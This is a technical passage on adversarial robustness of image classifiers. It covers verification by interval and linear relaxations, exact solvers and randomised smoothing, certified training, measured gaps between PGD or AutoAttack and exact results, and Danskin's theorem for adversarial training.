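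True robust accuracy similarly lies between certified accuracy, the lower bound, and empirical robust accuracy, the upper bound. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and colleagues (2026) use "false negatives" for robust inputs that a loose verifier fails to certify. (They use "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs certified, not for the upper bound described here.) A valid upper bound on the worst case never produces a false positive, but a failed certificate doesn't show whether the input is robust.

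Most verifiers compute an upper bound on each rival class's score minus the correct class's score, since the label cannot change while all these differences stay below zero. These bounds also limit the loss, because if the difference for rival i is at most uᵢ, the cross-entropy is at most ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ)). For example, with ten classes and a proven margin of 1 over each rival, the loss is at most about 1.46.

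### Following intervals through the network

The cheapest certificate tracks the range of values that each unit can take. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, start with a range of ±ε around each pixel value. If the inputs to a linear layer have ranges with midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs have ranges with

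midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where W contains the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values and b the constants that the layer adds. For a ReLU, one applies max(0, z) to both ends of the range. The whole calculation, called interval bound propagation or IBP, costs about as much as running the network twice.

For a unit in the first layer, IBP computes the exact range before the ReLU. Its half-width is ε‖w‖₁, the same amount by which the best response lowers the margin of a linear classifier. The bounds become loose when later layers combine several units, because IBP allows every unit to take its extreme value at the same time, which a single perturbation can rarely cause.

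A very small network shows the problem. It takes one number x between −1 and 1, and its two hidden units both compute ReLU(x). The output is the first unit minus the second:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is always 0. But each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so IBP allows the first to be 1 while the second is 0, which gives an upper bound of 1 on the output.

Gowal and colleagues remove some of this looseness at the last layer by subtracting the score formulas before bounding them. Suppose the correct class's score is 2h and a rival's score is h, where h is a hidden unit between 0 and 1. Bounding the scores separately gives a rival score of up to 1 and a correct score as low as 0, so the upper bound on the rival's lead is 1. Subtracting first gives a lead of −h, which is never above 0.

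### A triangle around each ReLU

Linear relaxations give tighter bounds by keeping track of how each unit depends on its input. Let z be the input to a ReLU, a its output, and l and u the lower and upper limits on z. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is always on or always off, and it is exactly linear over the range. Otherwise it is unstable, and the verifier replaces its kinked graph with the smallest convex region that contains it. This region is a triangle:

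a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Linear programming can then find the highest output consistent with these inequalities for every unit. The network's real values satisfy them too, so the result is an upper bound on the network's real output.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the first unit is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at least max(0, x). Their difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x), which has a maximum of 1/2 at x = 0. This is half the IBP bound. It is still above the true maximum because at x = 0 the triangle allows the first unit to be 1/2 and the second to be 0, although both are 0.

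Solving a linear program for every bound is slow. Faster methods such as CROWN use only one straight line above each ReLU and one below it. They substitute these lines backwards through the layers until the bound is a linear function of the input, whose maximum over an ℓ∞ ball has a simple formula. The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, the bound is then

1/2 + |1/2 − α|.

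A slope of 1/2 gives the triangle's bound of 1/2, while a slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of 1, which is no better than IBP. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every allowed slope gives a valid bound, so if the search stops too early, the certificate is looser but still correct.

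### The limit on relaxing one unit at a time

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the range of its input, can give a better bound than the linear program with a triangle for every unstable unit. The same limit applies to the many fast verifiers that solve the dual problem, a related problem in which every allowed solution gives a valid bound. In the example, the limit is 1/2.

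To find out whether the limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved this best linear program for real networks, which took over 22 CPU-years in all. The table gives the certified accuracy of two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, each with two hidden layers of 100 units:

| Training | Fast relaxation | Best relaxation | Exact solver, one-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% |
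| Training on a relaxation's upper bound | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% |

On the adversarially trained network, at least 27% of the test digits are robust but cannot be certified by any method in the family. The true share may be higher, because the exact solver ran out of time on some digits. On the other network, which had the same architecture, the relaxations came within four percentage points of the exact answer. The looseness of a relaxation therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

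One way to overcome the limit is to relax several units together. In the example, a joint relaxation of the two hidden units would include the constraint that they are always equal, so the bound would fall to 0. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes a partial form of this approach. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation.

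*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one unit at a time, but as a function of all the values it receives instead of just their weighted sum. Its fast algorithm certified more than the best possible method subject to the limit. This approach would not help in the example, where each unit receives only one value.

Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds than linear programming but takes much longer. Since one valid certificate is enough, Maleki and colleagues run a faster linear method first and use the semidefinite one only on the inputs the linear method fails to certify. On an MNIST network, this certified 36% of inputs in 72 minutes, compared with 22% in 156 minutes for the semidefinite method alone, which failed to converge on some inputs.

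### Exact answers by splitting

In the example, splitting the range at x = 0 makes the upper bound equal the true maximum. For x ≤ 0 both units are 0, and for x ≥ 0 both equal x, so the output is 0 in each half.

Mixed-integer programming turns this idea into a general method. It gives each unstable ReLU a variable s that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and adds the constraints

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ us,  a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

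With s = 1 the constraints force a = z, and with s = 0 they force a = 0, so they represent the network's behaviour exactly. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the triangle again.

Branch and bound splits the problem step by step. The verifier first computes a relaxed bound for the whole problem. If this bound does not prove the label safe, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off. It bounds each subproblem, discards those it has proved safe, and splits the others again. With n unstable units there can be 2ⁿ combinations, as expected for an NP-complete problem, but good bounds rule out large groups of them at once.

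Branch and bound also narrows the bracket around the worst case as it runs. The highest upper bound among the remaining subproblems bounds the worst case from above, and the loss at the most damaging input found so far bounds it from below. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tightens both bounds until they are within a chosen tolerance of each other. It looks for the smallest margin instead of the highest loss, so damaging inputs give the upper bound and relaxations give the lower one.

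These methods are complete, meaning that they settle every case if given unlimited time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that time limits make them incomplete in practice. Its verifier stops after 60 or 300 seconds, depending on the test. It solves up to 2,000 subproblems in parallel, and on smaller networks it passes a subproblem to a mixed-integer solver once few unstable ReLUs remain. It also repeatedly runs a 500-step gradient attack, because finding a single damaging input settles the question immediately.

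Researchers usually count an undecided input as not certified. Gowal and colleagues, for example, gave the exact solver ten minutes per image and tried a linear relaxation if it timed out. If the relaxation also failed, they counted the image as vulnerable. A timeout can therefore lower certified accuracy but never raise it.

### How large a network can be

The annual verification competition gives a rough idea of the sizes that complete verifiers attempt. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 results cover thirteen tools. The 2026 problems included these networks:

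| Network | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Five inputs, 300 ReLUs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255 |
| Residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | CIFAR-100, 17 or 19 convolutional layers |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | ImageNet, from one changed pixel to all of them |

These are the sizes that competitors attempted, and no tool had to solve every case. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If only one pixel of a picture can change, most ReLUs in even a very large network may stay on or stay off for every allowed change, which leaves the verifier few to split into separate cases. The transformers have only two or three layers, tiny by current standards, because they use many kinds of non-linear operation and are hard to verify.

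Ladner and colleagues also describe a harder test with networks trained to be easy to verify. Six networks of a standard seven-layer design, three of them widened, each classified 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture and left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided. Those cases took about 35 days of computing.

The worst result was for a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. The verifier certified 60.28% of the images and left 14.33% undecided, so we know only that the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

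### Training on the upper bound

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises only the loss that an attack finds. If the bound for a training image is 0.2, no attack can raise the loss on that image above 0.2.

Gowal and colleagues used IBP for this purpose. They compute a pessimistic cross-entropy loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. The training loss is a weighted average of this pessimistic loss and the ordinary loss. Training starts with the ordinary loss alone and ε = 0. Both ε and the weight on the pessimistic loss then increase gradually, with the weight usually ending at one half.

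This raised certified accuracy from 21.78% for the best earlier method to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Gowal and colleagues also certified 6.13% of images on ImageNet downscaled to 64 × 64 pixels, at ε = 1/255, where random guessing would score about 0.1%.

IBP works well even though its bound is loose for most networks, because training changes the network until the bound becomes fairly tight. Tighter linear relaxations have generally given worse results in training. To explain this, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise.

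The drawback is over-regularisation, meaning that training restricts the network more than robustness requires. Suppose the output of the small example is multiplied by a weight w. The true output is still always 0, but the IBP bound is |w|, so training on the bound pushes w towards zero for no benefit. In a real network, training on the bound also penalises any useful calculation in which the effects of different units partly cancel out.

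### Mixing the two bounds

Most current methods therefore combine an attack with IBP. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) · (loss under PGD) + α · (IBP bound on the loss),

where α is now a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only over a small box around the perturbation that an attack has found. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

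These mixed losses guarantee nothing by themselves. If the attack reaches a loss of 0.5, the IBP bound is 20 and α = 0.01, the mixed loss is about 0.70, while the worst-case loss could be anywhere from 0.5 to 20. The proof has to come from a complete verifier after training, and the IBP term is meant to make that verification feasible. Melis and colleagues varied α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet. As α decreased, ordinary accuracy rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

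Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from another (the teacher). In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network, which is accurate but hard to certify. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values just before its last layer. Averaged over six training runs on Tiny ImageNet, adding the teacher raised ordinary accuracy from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%.

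AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, attacks the student with PGD and trains it to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image. It adds the IBP term separately. With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Matching the teacher's probabilities gives the student a finite target instead, which may make the attack part of the loss easier to combine with the bound.

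The table shows ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first four rows come from Melis and colleagues and the last from the competition report:

| Training method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
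| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, competition networks | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |

At ε = 2/255, over-regularisation lowers pure IBP's certified accuracy by more than eight points and its ordinary accuracy by eleven. The mixed methods differ much less from one another. A competition network trained with plain MTL-IBP, without any teacher, did better on both measures than AD-CERT, whose 65.08% Melis and colleagues present as the best result for ReLU networks. Careful tuning seems to matter at least as much as the choice among these methods.

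The same caution applies to a direct comparison by Melis and colleagues, in which AD-CERT certified 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%. They used AD-CERT's settings for both methods and a different teacher from De Palma's. De Palma's own CC-Dist network reached 64.60%.

At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly changed, with all five networks between 35.28% and 35.84%. SortNet, which uses a different architecture, reaches 40.39%. Its design ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a margin above 2ε certifies the prediction without a relaxation.

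### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not certify the original network at all. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has probability p above one half, a theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter guarantees that this answer stays the same for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

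σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.64. The reason is that a small change to the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of each answer cannot change much.

The network can be of any size or design, because the method only needs to run it. But p has to be estimated from samples, and certifying large distances requires a great many. Even if every sample gives the same answer, 100 samples certify a distance of only 1.5σ at 99.9% confidence, 1,000 certify 2.5σ, and 100,000 certify 3.8σ. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so there could be about ten false certificates among 10,000 pictures.

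De Palma notes that smoothing is most effective for Euclidean distance. Covering the ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74, the distance to the ball's corners. With σ = 0.5, the network would have to give the same answer on 99.97% of noisy copies, even though the noise's standard deviation is half the range from black to white. At ε = 2/255 the required radius is 0.43, and with σ = 0.25 about 96% agreement is enough.

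A smoothing certificate also does not limit the search gap of an attack on the original network, because that network may be easy to fool at an input where the smoothed classifier is provably robust.

### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to one input and one perturbation set. A proof for ε = 8/255 does not cover a change of 9/255, a small rotation, or a single pixel turned from black to white. Covering the single-pixel change requires a proof for an ℓ0 set, which allows any change to a limited number of pixels. Exact verification must then account for every choice of pixels, and there are about 80 million ways to choose three from an MNIST image. *FocusBranch* (2026) performs exact ℓ0 verification for networks with up to thousands of neurons.

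The proof also depends on the software being correct. In the 2026 competition, one early-stage tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, two established tools gave 94 and 58, and the winner gave one. Some test problems were built with damaging inputs that PGD has difficulty finding, to catch verifiers that wrongly report that no such input exists. Rounding is also a problem because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

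Certified accuracy covers only the pictures that someone has checked. A figure of 64% on 10,000 test pictures estimates the share of new pictures from the same source that can be certified, to within about one percentage point, but does not identify which ones are safe. Each new picture needs its own certificate, and for the wide CIFAR-10 network about one in seven would still be undecided after 1,000 seconds.

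## How large the gap is where it has been measured

Measuring a search gap requires knowing the best response, which an exact solver can find for some networks. A few studies have run attacks and exact solvers on the same inputs. Some measure how much larger the attack's perturbation is than the smallest one that changes the label. Others fix ε and count the inputs on which the attack misses a damaging perturbation that exists. Because these studies do not compare losses, they do not give the search gap itself.

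These two measures are closely related. Suppose the smallest damaging perturbation for an input has size 0.10, but the smallest one an attack can find has size 0.11. An evaluation with this attack is wrong if ε lies between 0.10 and 0.11, and right otherwise. An error in distance therefore affects the evaluation only for inputs whose nearest label change is slightly closer than ε.

### The nearest label change

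In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The attack uses gradient descent to minimise the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that disappears once the network gives that label. They then used the exact solver Reluplex to check whether a smaller perturbation would produce the same label, and narrowed the range of possible values for the minimum size until it was less than 0.001 wide.

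The networks had to be tiny. Each had three layers with 24 hidden units per layer, and the one with standard training labelled 97% of MNIST digits correctly. The other had the same design but used adversarial training with PGD. Carlini and colleagues took ten digits and tried all nine wrong labels for each, which made 90 searches per network and distance measure. The table covers the searches that Reluplex finished:

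| Training and distance | Finished | Attack's average distance | True average minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the improvement from each search, so it differs from the improvement in the average distance. The 34.9% is weak evidence because it comes from only six finished searches.

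Including the unfinished searches lowers the average gap for the standard network under ℓ∞ from 11.6% to 6.0%. The lower figure is less reliable because, when Reluplex ran out of time, Carlini and colleagues used the smallest distance it had found so far, and the true minimum may be smaller.

Individual errors were much larger than the average. In many searches, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. For example, if the attack finds a perturbation of size 0.20 but the true minimum is 40% lower, at 0.12, an evaluation at ε = 0.15 would wrongly count the digit as safe from that label. The worst cases Carlini and colleagues describe came from a 9 on the adversarially trained network, where the solver improved on the attack by 21% to 47%, depending on the target label.

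These errors came from local minima. For most target labels in the worst cases, gradient descent began by moving away from the smallest damaging perturbation. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards that perturbation, gradient descent converged to it. Moving the image randomly first did not help significantly, so restarts would probably not have corrected these errors. An attack that did badly for one target label also tended to do badly for others on the same digit, so nine targeted attacks are less informative than nine independent attempts.

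Carlini and colleagues see the small average error as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about attacks that use only gradients. The conjecture allows for worse perturbations that such attacks rarely find, so the large individual errors are compatible with it. But those errors show that worse perturbations exist even in a network with fewer than 100 hidden units.

The solver also confirmed that adversarial training had made this network more robust. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks under ℓ∞, the average minimum distance to a label change rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack give nearly the same factor, 4.3, because they were too large by similar proportions for both networks. In seven of the 35 searches, however, the minimum distance was smaller after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

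Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks had an average error of a few per cent on small networks, and they call such attacks "very reliable approximators of the decision boundary distance". That average error is small enough for comparing networks. But the defence they propose, Counter Attack, runs an attack on each input to check how robust the network's answer is, so it has to allow for the largest errors, which can be far above the average.

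### Digits that PGD misses

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) fixed ε and ran both PGD and an exact solver on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. For five combinations of network and ε, the solver either found a damaging perturbation or proved that none existed for each digit. One network was fully connected, had 400 ReLUs and was adversarially trained. The other four were convolutional, had 4,804 ReLUs each and were trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

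| Training | ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable digits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Upper bound | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Upper bound | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Upper bound | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Upper bound | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. It leaves out digits that the network mislabels without any attack, because PGD did not cause those errors. At ε = 0.4, for instance, the network mislabels 26.13% of clean digits, and another 22.85% are correct but vulnerable. PGD finds a damaging perturbation for 13.09% of all digits and misses one for 9.76%, which is 43% of the vulnerable ones.

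PGD's estimate of robust accuracy is off by less than one percentage point in the first two rows and by almost ten in the last. The increase with ε is consistent with the curvature bounds, in which the possible error of a straight-line approximation grows with ε². It may also have other causes, because each row describes a different network, trained for its own ε.

Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss a digit's adversarial examples when the smallest perturbation that changes the model's label was close to ε in size. Damaging perturbations then make up only a small part of the ε-ball. The distance errors that Carlini and colleagues measured would produce the same pattern, since an attack that overshoots the smallest perturbation by 12% fails only when that perturbation is just below ε.

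### An "eight" that an exact solver turned into a "two"

Gowal and colleagues examined one such miss. They attacked an image of an 8 from the MNIST test set at ε = 0.1, using 200 PGD steps and ten restarts. The network had four convolutional layers and two large fully connected ones, and was trained with interval bounds. It still classified PGD's most damaging image as an 8, but an exact solver found another image within the same ball that the network classified as a 2.

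To see what had gone wrong, Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on a flat slice through the ball that contained the clean picture and both perturbations. They give two reasons for the miss:

- The network read the picture as a 2 only in one corner of the slice. PGD moves by a set distance and then returns to the ball, so it can bounce between the edges near a corner without reaching it. Avoiding this requires sufficiently small steps towards the end of the search.
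- Over a large part of the ball, the gradient pointed towards the perturbation that PGD eventually found. Following it led the search away from the corner where the label changed.

Smaller steps would reduce the bouncing but would not correct a gradient that points the wrong way. PGD can bounce only if some pixels' slopes change sign during the search. If every slope kept its sign, repeated steps would push each pixel to its limit, and PGD would reach a corner whatever its step size.

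The slice shows two of 784 directions, so it cannot rule out another uphill route to the damaging corner. Ten failed restarts do not rule one out either, because even if a quarter of starting points led to the 2, all ten would miss it about 6% of the time.

### A search with no starting point

Exact solvers avoid local maxima but can take exponential time. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) uses semidefinite programming instead. The method replaces the attacker's problem with a convex one that can be solved in polynomial time, then turns the solution into a perturbation. A convex problem has no inferior local maxima, so the result does not depend on where a search starts.

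The method gains this advantage by allowing a larger perturbation. For a classifier that depends on the sign of a function g, the algorithm looks for a perturbation of size at most γε, where γ is at least 1, that makes g at least as large as its maximum over the ball of radius ε. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 2, for example, the algorithm either finds a damaging perturbation no larger than 0.2 or proves that none exists within 0.1.

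For quadratic functions of n inputs, Awasthi and colleagues prove this guarantee with γ on the order of √(log n), which is about 2.6 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, ignoring a constant factor. For a range of sizes, the algorithm may therefore neither find a perturbation within ε nor rule one out.

Awasthi and colleagues also designed a semidefinite attack for two-layer ReLU networks and compared it with PGD on MNIST. Such an attack is a useful check on PGD because it searches very differently. But a damaging perturbation it finds counts as a miss by PGD only if its size is at most ε, since PGD searches only within that radius.

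### AutoAttack and certificates on the same networks

For larger networks, subtracting certified accuracy from accuracy under an attack gives only an upper limit on the share of inputs that are vulnerable but that the attack missed. The difference also includes robust inputs for which the proof was too loose or ran out of time.

Tjeng and colleagues' results show how much the mixture can vary. Their solver reached its limit of 20 minutes on some inputs for the networks below, but it also found damaging perturbations that PGD had missed. Each of those is a proven miss:

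| Training and dataset | ε | Total difference | Proven misses | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite upper bound, MNIST | 0.1 | 19.30 | 2.85 | 16.45 |
| Adversarial, MNIST | 0.1 | 3.11 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| Linear upper bound, MNIST | 0.3 | 4.49 | 4.42 | 0.07 |
| Linear upper bound, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 0.36 |
| Linear upper bound, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The figures are percentage points of the whole test set. In the first row, most of the difference comes from inputs that the solver could not decide, while in the third, nearly all of it comes from inputs where PGD missed an existing adversarial example. At least some of the undecided digits in the first row are robust, because an earlier semidefinite verifier had certified 372 digits on which this solver timed out.

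Gowal and colleagues tested their largest MNIST network, trained with interval bounds for ε = 0.4, at several radii. The gap between the error PGD found and the verified upper limit grew with ε. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts gave error rates of 3.90% at ε = 0.2, 6.12% at 0.3 and 10.34% at 0.4. The verified upper limits were 4.48%, 8.05% and 14.88%, so the gap rose from 0.58 to 4.54 percentage points. The rise could come from PGD missing more adversarial examples or from the verifier leaving more digits undecided.

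Melis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the networks from their direct comparison of AD-CERT and CC-Dist, and on adversarially trained teachers. The table sets the results on CIFAR-10 beside the certified accuracies:

| Network | ε | AutoAttack | Certified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 68.38% | 65.20% | 3.18 |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 69.97% | 59.80% | 10.17 |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 36.46% | 35.60% | 0.86 |
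| CC-Dist | 8/255 | 35.69% | 34.55% | 1.14 |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 2/255 | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 8/255 | 41.99% | about 0% | about 42 |

The AD-CERT network at ε = 8/255 gives the tightest result in the table. AutoAttack missed a damaging perturbation for at most 0.86% of the pictures. The network labels 53.49% of clean pictures correctly. AutoAttack breaks some of these, amounting to 17.03% of all pictures, so it found a damaging perturbation for at least 95% of the correctly labelled pictures that have one. For the AD-CERT network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy was 98.55% under AutoAttack and 98.53% certified, so AutoAttack missed at most about two digits in 10,000.

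At ε = 2/255 the evidence is weaker, and it is unclear which network is more robust. The true robust accuracy of the AD-CERT network lies between its certified accuracy of 65.20% and its AutoAttack accuracy of 68.38%. For the CC-Dist network, the corresponding bounds are 59.80% and 69.97%. The CC-Dist network could be more robust but harder to verify, or AutoAttack could have missed perturbations that fool it.

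The differences of 42 and 72 points for the teachers are almost no evidence about AutoAttack, because Melis and colleagues could not verify any of the samples they tried. They tried the first ten for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per sample. Even the certified accuracy of "about 0%" is a rough estimate. If those samples are typical, ten failures show, at 95% confidence, only that the verifier could certify no more than 26% of pictures.

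### Which networks have exact answers

Whether a solver finishes often depends more on how the network was trained than on its size. Tjeng and colleagues verified two convolutional networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. In the network trained on an upper bound, an average of 121 ReLUs per digit could switch on or off within the ball, and the solver took 3.5 seconds. In the adversarially trained network, 546 could switch, and the solver took 136 seconds and left 3% of digits undecided. Because of those undecided digits, PGD could have missed anywhere from 3% to 50% of the vulnerable digits on this network.

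In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adversarial training made verification easier than standard training did. Under ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 81 of 90 searches on the adversarially trained network and 38 on the standard one. Carlini and colleagues found no significant difference between the networks in how many ReLUs switched between the clean and the altered digit. The two results are compatible because Tjeng and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on an upper bound, rather than with standard training.

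Tjeng and colleagues' solver also settled all but 0.31% of CIFAR-10 pictures for a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs. That network had been trained by minimising an upper bound, and it mislabelled 72.93% of clean pictures. For large networks with normal training, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes exact solving as computationally prohibitive.

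Attack estimates were fairly close to the exact results on average, but exact results exist only for small networks and those trained to be verifiable. The Carlini–Wagner attack overestimated ℓ∞ distances by about 12% on average, and PGD overstated robust accuracy on MNIST by 0.3 to 3.1 points for ε up to 0.3 where the solver settled every digit. At ε = 0.4 the overstatement was 9.8 points. Errors on individual inputs were much larger. Exact search reduced the distance found by the attack by up to 47%, and a PGD search with ten restarts missed a label change altogether. For an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, such as the teacher at ε = 8/255, the 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and there is no useful lower limit.

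## What training on an approximate worst case achieves

Attacks and certificates do not settle how robust most adversarially trained networks are. Training could still provide a guarantee if each update provably lowered the robust loss. But each update uses the gradient of the loss at the perturbation the attack returned, and it can raise the robust loss even when that perturbation is a best response. If the perturbation is only a stationary point, training can stop while the robust loss is still high.

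### Danskin's theorem

For one input, write g(θ, δ) for the loss and φ(θ) for its maximum over the perturbation set S, which is the robust loss on that input. The best response usually changes as θ changes, so it is not obvious how to differentiate φ. John Danskin solved this problem in 1967. His theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, as an ℓ∞ ball is, and the gradient of g in θ to change continuously with θ and δ. The slope of φ in any direction h is then

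φ′(θ; h) = max over best responses δ* of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ*).

The formula has no term for how the best response moves as θ changes. After a tiny change in θ, only perturbations whose loss was already at or extremely near the maximum can have the highest loss, so the slope of φ depends only on the current best responses. If there is only one, φ is differentiable, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, with that perturbation held fixed.

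Adversarial training relies on this last case. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the usual interpretation, that the gradient of the robust loss is the gradient at the optimal perturbation. It adds that the theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD does not solve the inner maximisation exactly. A difficulty remains even when the attack is exact.

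### Two best responses

Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary from Danskin's theorem. Let h be the parameter gradient at any best response. According to the corollary, if h is not zero, then −h is a descent direction for the robust loss, so a small enough step along −h lowers that loss.

Their proof puts h into Danskin's formula. The chosen best response is one of those in the maximum, so φ′(θ; h) is at least h · h, which is positive. This shows that the robust loss rises along +h, which would imply that it falls along −h if φ were differentiable. But φ can have a kink where two best responses have different gradients, and a function can rise in both directions from a kink, as |t| does at t = 0. The slope along −h is the maximum of −h · ∇θ g over the best responses, and a best response other than the chosen one can make it positive.

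Suppose the model has two parameters and the input has two best responses, A and B, both with a loss of 3. Let the parameter gradient be a = (1, 1) at A and b = (−2, 1) at B. The table shows how quickly the losses change per unit of step size:

| Direction of step | Loss at A | Loss at B | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −a = (−1, −1) | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| −b = (2, −1) | +1 | −5 | +1 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

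A step against the gradient at either A or B lowers the loss there but raises it at the other, so the robust loss rises at rate 1, however small the step. The attack does not cause this, since A and B are both exact best responses.

The third direction comes from the convex hull of the two gradients, the set of weighted averages of a and b with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The shortest vector in the hull is (2/3)a + (1/3)b = (0, 1), and stepping against it lowers both losses. The same method works for any number of best responses. If v is the shortest vector in the hull, then v · g is at least v · v for every gradient g in the hull, since otherwise moving from v towards g would give a shorter vector. The slope of the robust loss along −v is therefore at most −v · v. If v is zero, no direction lowers the robust loss to first order.

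Even a linear classifier can have this problem. Suppose an input with label +1 has one pixel with the value 1 and a hundred others with the value 0, and let ε = 0.1. Suppose also that the classifier has a positive weight on the first pixel and zero weights on the rest. The attacker lowers the score as much as possible by reducing the first pixel to 0.9. Changes to the other pixels don't affect the score, so the attacker can change them in any way within ε and still have a best response.

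With the logistic loss, the update adds a small multiple of the attacked input to the weights. If the attacker moved the hundred pixels by ±0.1, each gets a small weight that a future attacker can exploit. The worst-case margin, y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁, changes in proportion to 0.9² − 100 × 0.1² = −0.19, so the robust loss rises for every positive step size. If the attacker left those pixels alone, the margin would change in proportion to +0.81 and the robust loss would fall. FGSM leaves them alone if it treats the sign of a zero slope as zero. In a large batch, random choices for these pixels would partly cancel, making the problem less severe.

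### A corrected direction

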